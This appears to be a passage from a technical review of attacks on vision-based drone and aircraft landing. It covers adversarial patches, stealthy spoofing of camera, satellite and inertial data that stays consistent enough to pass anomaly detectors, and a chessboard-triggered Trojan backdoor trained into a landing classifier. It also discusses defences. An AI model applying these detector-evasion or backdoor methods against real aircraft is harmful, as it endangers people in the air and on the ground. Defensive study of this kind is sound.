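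Bansal and colleagues define a landing as safe if, from a given set of starting positions, every position the aircraft could reach by the landing time is inside the landing region and none of its possible paths touches an obstacle. This definition would suit an attack study, but they applied it to varied conditions in simulation, not to an attacker.

Researchers at UC Irvine used a patterned umbrella against drones that follow a person. The pattern caused the tracking neural network to register a person moving away, so the drone kept flying closer to keep its following distance. A landing system that judges height from a pad's apparent size might be open to a similar error, although a flat pad is a different target from an umbrella held up in front of a camera.

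Patches on vehicle roofs better match a drone's view of a pad from above. The printed-decal study by Shrestha and colleagues, described earlier, also used heat maps to show which parts of the image the network relied on. The decal weakened the evidence for the vehicle underneath it, and the network did not rely on the decal itself. If patches on pads work the same way, they would be more likely to hide a pad than to move its estimated centre. The drone would then hover or abort instead of landing in the wrong place.

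### False images that match the other sensors

In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) carried out the most complete attack on a landing drone by altering the data that a simulated drone received from its camera, satellite receiver and inertial sensors. The abstract refers to changing images of the landing markers, but the attacker does not alter the pad or the markers themselves.

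The drone had to follow a moving ground vehicle in one task and land on it in the other. An ArUco marker on the vehicle showed the drone where to go. The software also ran an anomaly detector, which compared the sensor readings with those the drone's own motion should produce.

An attacker who altered only the images would make them contradict the drone's other sensors. Suppose a false image made the drone fly 1 m east. The inertial sensors and satellite receiver would record that movement, while the image showed the drone still centred over the marker. Khazraei and colleagues therefore falsified all the sensor data together, including the images.

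The attack repeats with each new reading. The attacker first estimates the drone's true position from the genuine data. The attacker also tracks a false offset, the difference between the drone's true state and the false state presented to the software. The attacker then subtracts this offset from the satellite and inertial readings, leaving their natural noise in place. To make the false image match, the attacker calculates where the marker would appear from the false position, and how large it would be. The controller then steers using this consistent but false data.

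The offset starts very small and grows only in ways the drone's physics allow. In the main tests it began as a roll angle of 0.01. If that is in radians, it is about half a degree. The software can't detect this tilt, so it doesn't correct it. A tilt of that size would accelerate a drone sideways at about 0.1 m/s² and, ignoring air resistance, carry it 1 m in about 4.5 seconds and 3 m in about 8.

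For this attack, the attacker has to read and replace the camera images and sensor data before they reach the controller, and needs a good model of how the drone moves. The attacker also has to locate the marker, using either the genuine images or a separate tracker on the vehicle. Khazraei and colleagues assume that a weakness in the drone's communication network provides access to the images and sensor data, but they don't demonstrate this.

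The simulated drone ended up 3 m off course in the following task and 1 m from the marker in the landing task. In both cases the vehicle had by then left the real camera's view, so these distances aren't the most the attack could achieve. They depend partly on how high the drone was flying, because a lower camera sees less ground.

The study doesn't give the marker's size, so it is unclear how badly the drone missed. A drone 1 m off centre would miss the 1.5 m pad in the example above, but would land with 25 cm to spare on a pad 3 m wide.

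### What the anomaly detectors caught

Khazraei and colleagues tested two detectors, each set to raise a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. One applied a chi-squared test to the difference between predicted and measured values, on the same principle as the residual test for runway corners. The other was a neural network trained to recognise abnormal sequences.

| Falsified data | Chi-squared detector | Neural detector |
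|---|---|---|
| Images and sensors, starting offset 0.01 | About 1% in both tasks | About 1% in both tasks |
| Images and sensors, starting offset 0.1 | 26% following, 55% landing | 55% following, 79% landing |
| Images only, drone 0.2 m off | 1% and 33% | 5% and 33% |
| Images only, drone 0.4 m off | 79% and 65% | 42% and 64% |

The last two rows also cover both tasks, but the study's text and captions disagree about which figures belong to which.

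With a small starting offset, the detectors raised alarms no more often than without an attack. When only the images were false, the chi-squared test usually raised an alarm before the drone was half a metre off course. In one task, both detectors always raised an alarm once the deviation reached 0.6 m. This is good evidence for comparing the camera with sensors that an attacker can't reach.

The detection rates are probably optimistic for a working drone. They apply to each time step, so at 10 readings a second, a 1 per cent false alarm rate would mean a false alarm about every 10 seconds. An operator would need a stricter threshold, and the detector would then catch fewer attacks.

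The image-only rates don't apply to a copied marker on the ground. A false image conflicts with the inertial sensors because the marker doesn't move in the picture as the drone's motion requires, but a physical copy moves correctly wherever it is placed. Only its location is false, and the software can detect this only if it has the pad's expected position. Ordinary satellite positions can be wrong by several metres, so they might not distinguish a pad from a copy placed beside it.

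### A trigger planted in training

*An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* tested a Trojan, or backdoor, which an attacker trains into a network before the drone flies. The network works normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the image.

The researchers, mostly at North Carolina A&T State University, filmed various landing pads from a drone and extracted more than 5,000 images. They used 60 per cent for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing. They trained VGG16, a standard image classifier, to identify landing zones and obstacles. They added a small chessboard pattern to 30 per cent of the training images and mislabelled those images, so that the network learned to associate the pattern with a wrong answer. The abstract names the network as DroNet, but the method section describes only VGG16.

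The trained network was right on 96.4 per cent of clean test images and 73.3 per cent of images with the trigger. The researchers describe this drop as a significant vulnerability, though the Trojan is fairly weak, because the network was still right on most of the triggered images.

Some of the drop may come from the chessboard covering part of the pad rather than from the Trojan. The study doesn't report how a network trained only on clean images handled pads with a chessboard on them. The clean score may also be too high, because neighbouring video frames look almost the same and the study doesn't report whether frames from the same video appear in both the training and test sets.

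The experiment measured labels on stored images. It involved no flights and didn't measure error in metres, so it doesn't show where a drone would have landed.

A Trojan trigger can look like an adversarial patch, but the two work for different reasons. A patch attack leaves the network unchanged, so the attacker has to search for a pattern that exploits an existing weakness. To plant a Trojan, the attacker chooses a pattern first and then uses altered images to create the weakness during training. The pattern can therefore be very simple, and it will probably have little effect on a network that wasn't trained on those images.

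Patches and Trojans also need different defences. Training on attacked images can make a network less sensitive to patches. To guard against a Trojan, a developer has to know where the training images and labels came from, because ordinary tests on clean images won't reveal it. With 30 per cent of a dataset altered, anyone who looked through a sample should notice the chessboards.

### A pad texture that helps the network

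An experiment in *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the surface of a pad can change how well a network locates it. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and MIT, reversed the patch search described earlier by looking for the pattern with the smallest average loss instead of the largest. For the pad, the loss was the squared error in its estimated position.

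The researchers first trained a network on 20,000 simulated images of a landing pad, taken from positions in a cone above it. The network estimated how far the pad was from the drone in two horizontal directions. They then kept the network fixed, optimised the pad's texture for it, and let the simulated drone land using the network's estimates. They also simulated weather such as fog and dust.

Salman and colleagues found that the drone landed faster and more reliably on the optimised pad than on a standard one, but they give the landing results only as a chart. They don't report a landing test on a pad that was merely brighter or had more contrast, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit required optimisation.

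Printed versions of such patterns helped a standard classifier recognise household objects. The researchers photographed four objects, none of them a landing pad, in 18 poses each, with and without a printed patch. The classifier recognised a toy racing car in 22 per cent of poses without the patch and 83 per cent with it. For a toy plane, the figures were 67 and 83 per cent.

Salman and colleagues argue that helpful patterns should be possible wherever harmful ones are, because the same method produces both. The reverse probably holds for pads, so if one texture can improve a network's position estimate, another can make it worse. But the experiment did not measure a hostile texture, so it doesn't show how far one could move a landing. Misleading the network may also be harder than helping it. A texture can help just by making the pad stand out in fog, but an attacker who wants a particular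 wrong landing spot has to control the direction and size of the error.

This network is also harder to monitor than one that finds corners, because it outputs the two position values directly and leaves no spare measurements for a residual test.

### Which results carry over to runways

The displacements of 1 m and 3 m come from a small drone flying low and can't be applied directly to an airliner, for which even 3 m would use only a fifth of the room on either side. False data that follow the aircraft's own dynamics could also deceive an airliner's autopilot on approach, but the attacker would have to falsify the inertial data as well as the images. That should be much harder on an airliner with several separate inertial units.

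The detector results are another reason to use the cross-checks that would expose some decoy runways. Without satellite navigation, inertial sensors can still reveal a false image whose movement doesn't match the aircraft's motion, but not a false runway that has been in view from the start.

Results about surface patterns transfer poorly to runway detection because an approaching aircraft sees the ground at a shallow angle. A Trojan depends less on the viewing angle, because its trigger could be a large, plain shape that remains visible from far away, and the attacker could train the network on the views it will have in service. Nobody appears to have tested whether a trigger could make a runway detector report a consistent set of false corners, which is harder than changing a label. Such a test matters most to developers who train on images from several organisations.
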